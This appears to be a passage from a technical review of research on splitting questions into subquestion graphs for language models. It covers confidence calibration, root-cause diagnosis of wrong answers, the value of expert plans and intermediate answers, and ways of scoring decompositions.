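The poor calibration comes partly from having only ten samples per node. If all ten agree, the answer gets an estimated probability of 100%. Adding one imaginary sample for each possible answer fixes much of this. With two possible answers, ten out of ten becomes 11/12, or 92%. The change lowered the calibration error to 0.147 and barely affected the ranking.

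The graph method's better ranking may partly reflect its larger number of samples, about 41 per question compared with ten for the other sampling methods. Chains of thought ranked answers better with Qwen3-32B on the same questions (0.776 compared with 0.756) and with both models on a second dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. The graph method was therefore ahead in only one of four combinations of model and dataset, even though it always had the gold graph.

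The graph method also did worse on longer questions. On four-step questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 39.3% of answers exactly right with the graph method and 50.4% with chains of thought. This is probably because the model has to take earlier answers as given at each node, while in a free chain of thought it can still correct them.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the gold edges with edges generated by Llama-3.1-70B. On the 446 questions where the generated edges formed a valid graph but differed from the gold one, the word-overlap score for final answers fell from 0.657 to 0.599 and the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.738. With the graph in the prompt, the same replacement lowered the answer score by only 0.002. A model can ignore a bad edge in a prompt, but in the computation the edges determine which earlier answers each step receives. This test kept the gold subquestions, so it doesn't measure the effect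 of a missing or misguided step.

### Multiplying confidence in separate claims

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) uses a similar idea to judge whether an agent has completed its task. A language model splits the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims that are each necessary and together sufficient, and attaches evidence from the agent's log to each one. Separate calls then estimate the probability of each claim, and the product of these estimates is the confidence in success. For a bug fix, the claims might be that the reported bug is gone (0.9) and that the fix caused no new defects (0.7), giving a confidence of 0.63.

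The tests used agents that ran on recent models, including GPT-5.5. The table compares this method with asking the same judge, Qwen-3.8 27B, for a single overall confidence.

| Task set | Calibration error, single / product | AUROC, single / product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.18 / 0.09 | 0.66 / 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows) | 0.49 / 0.13 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
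| SkillsBench (long tasks using written skills) | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.65 / 0.65 |

Here calibration improves a lot but ranking mostly doesn't, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found with Llama-3.1-70B. One reason is probably that the single estimates were far too high, and multiplying numbers below 1 gives a lower estimate. That can't be the whole explanation, since King and colleagues report that the gains persist after a standard correction for overconfidence.

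In both studies, a graph helped more when it structured the calculation than when a model merely read it. When King and colleagues showed the judge the finished graph and asked for one overall confidence, the calibration error was 0.35, hardly better than the 0.38 without a graph. Estimating the confidence in each claim separately and multiplying the estimates reduced the error to 0.10.

A bad split distorts the product in predictable ways. If the model omits a necessary claim, the confidence is too high. If it divides one claim into two that are always true or false together, the confidence is too low. Two such claims at 0.9 each give 0.81, though the right figure is 0.9. King and colleagues found that the method worked well even though the splits did not fully meet the requirements.

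### Which step to check first

Someone diagnosing a wrong final answer could start with the node that has the lowest confidence. Liu and colleagues tested this on questions the graph method had answered wrongly. They defined the root cause as the first node with a wrong answer but all correct inputs. The lowest-confidence node was the root cause in 70.0% of cases.

Short graphs have few candidates for the root cause, so a random choice would often find it. In an appendix, the confidence scores separate right from wrong answers about equally well at the first, second and third nodes (AUROC 0.729, 0.740 and 0.758), but the appendix gives no chance rate for finding the root cause. The accuracy figures for each question length imply about 490 wrong answers to two-step questions, 310 to three-step questions and 246 to four-step questions. A random choice would find the root cause in a half, a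 third and a quarter of these cases respectively, or about 39% overall.

The ranking is therefore clearly better than chance, though 70% is less impressive than it sounds. A stricter baseline would always choose the position where errors most often begin, which needs no confidence scores. The test also used the gold graph. If the real fault is instead a missing step, every node in the graph may be right, and the least confident one will not be the source of the error.

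### How far a correct split helps

If wrong decompositions were the main cause of errors, giving a model the right one should prevent most of them. Wang and colleagues tested this with their 371 questions about scientific tables, each with an expert-written plan. Four models answered with no plan, with their own plan, or with the expert's.

| Model | No plan | Own plan | Expert's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
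| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21.3% | 23.2% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 41.5% | 36.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.7% | 34.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-80B | 49.3% | 41.8% | 49.1% |

The quality of the plan matters, since models scored 4 to 11 points higher with the expert's plan than with their own. But the expert's plan raised accuracy by at most 6 points over having no plan, and not at all for the largest model. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by how well they carry out the steps.

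Their analysis of individual errors seems to suggest the opposite. Among 98 wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, 73% began with a misunderstanding of the question and only 17% with a calculation error. Both findings can be true. The researchers recorded only the earliest fatal error in each answer, so a model that misread the question might have miscalculated later anyway. Following someone else's plan also seems to hurt performance in itself, which would hide part of the benefit of a correct plan.

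*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) found a similar balance on grade-school mathematics. It gave plans to a small diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage at once rather than writing from left to right. Among the problems the model still got wrong, 59% had a correct plan but wrong arithmetic, and 16% had a wrong plan. The model followed the plans it received. Plans with the wrong strategy lowered accuracy by 16.3 points, compared with 1.1 points for plans with the right strategy but wrong numbers. Errors in the decomposition may be less common than errors in the steps but more harmful when they occur.

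Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom Final Exam*, compared the value of subquestions with the value of their answers. They collected 449 university problems, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering, with solutions from the course instructors. A language model divided each solution into subquestions and answers, and human experts checked the result. One problem, with an 11-step solution, is to find the current that flows between two short-circuited metal plates with a charged, slightly conducting slab between them. One of its subquestions is how the electric field at a plate depends on the charge, and the answer is the formula.

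The researchers then took the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed, 126 in text and 70 with images. They first tested each step separately, supplying all the earlier steps and their answers. The model typically got about 80% to 90% of these steps right. They then supplied part of the solution, as subquestions with or without answers, and asked for the final answer.

Supplying answers to the subquestions helped more than supplying the subquestions alone, especially in the middle of a solution. One subquestion with its answer could help nearly as much as a series of subquestions without answers. The paper shows these gains as curves and gives no overall figure. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's main difficulty is deriving correct intermediate values and carrying them forward, more than knowing which questions to ask.

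They also conclude that skill at single steps is not the main bottleneck, but their numbers don't support this. The failed text problems had 10.9 steps on average. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes all 11 steps only 9% of the time, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes them 31% of the time. Errors at single steps could therefore explain most of the failures, even if combining steps adds no difficulty.

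Answers help more than subquestions partly because they contain more information. The formula for the field also shows the model that the field was worth calculating, whereas the subquestion leaves the model to do the calculation. The result is still useful for diagnosis, because a developer may gain more by supplying one verified value from the middle of a solution than by supplying a detailed plan.

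### More than one right split

All the graph scores above depend on a single gold graph, but many questions have several valid splits. The *Metropolis* question can be answered in three steps through Vienna, or in two if the model looks up Lang's country of birth directly. If the gold graph has three steps, the two-step version will seem to be missing one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't account for every valid alternative.

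The scoring allows for some differences from the gold decomposition. A generated subquestion matches a gold one if a text-comparison model judges the two similar enough, and an edge counts as recovered even if it passes through extra steps. This tolerates a finer split than the gold one but not a coarser one. Requiring direct edges lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall edge score from 0.890 to 0.841.

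The similarity threshold has a larger effect. Averaged over the nine models, the share of gold steps recovered was 0.913 with a lenient threshold, 0.836 with the one the researchers chose and 0.504 with a strict one. Using a different text-comparison model at the chosen threshold lowered it to 0.523. The order of the models hardly changed, so the scores are a reasonable guide to which model builds better graphs, but not to how often a model's graph is wrong.

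A model can score poorly on its decomposition graph and still answer accurately. Some questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA compare two facts that each take a separate chain of lookups to find, such as which of two films has the older director. Llama-3.1-70B recovered only 30.8% of the gold edges for these questions, but its answers were exactly right 97.6% of the time when it used chains of thought. We can't tell from the edge score whether many of its graphs were valid alternatives or whether they were wrong and the model didn't need them to answer. These questions are also easier because they offer only two options.

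We can avoid this problem by judging a split by its properties, without a gold graph. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) rates each fact in a decomposition by whether it is true, whether it is relevant to the conclusion and whether it repeats another fact. King and colleagues check whether the smaller claims together imply the larger one. Both the two-step and three-step versions of the *Metropolis* question could pass either test. The faulty version that asks where Lang made the film should fail, because its answers don't imply where he was born.

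These checks still depend on conventions. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) tested whether 1,500 generated graphs kept claims separate, avoided invented content and had valid connections. Connections scored lowest, because models sometimes skipped "transitive" edges in complex answers. Liu and colleagues tell models to leave out transitive edges, meaning direct links between two steps that a third already connects. If both papers use the word the same way, a graph could pass one test and fail the other.

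The choice of split also affects what a diagnosis can show. If a model thinks Lang was born in Berlin, the three-step version shows the wrong city, while the two-step version shows only the wrong country, which could also come from a mistake in geography. Comparing where two models make their first errors is therefore meaningful only if both use the same split or someone has matched their steps.
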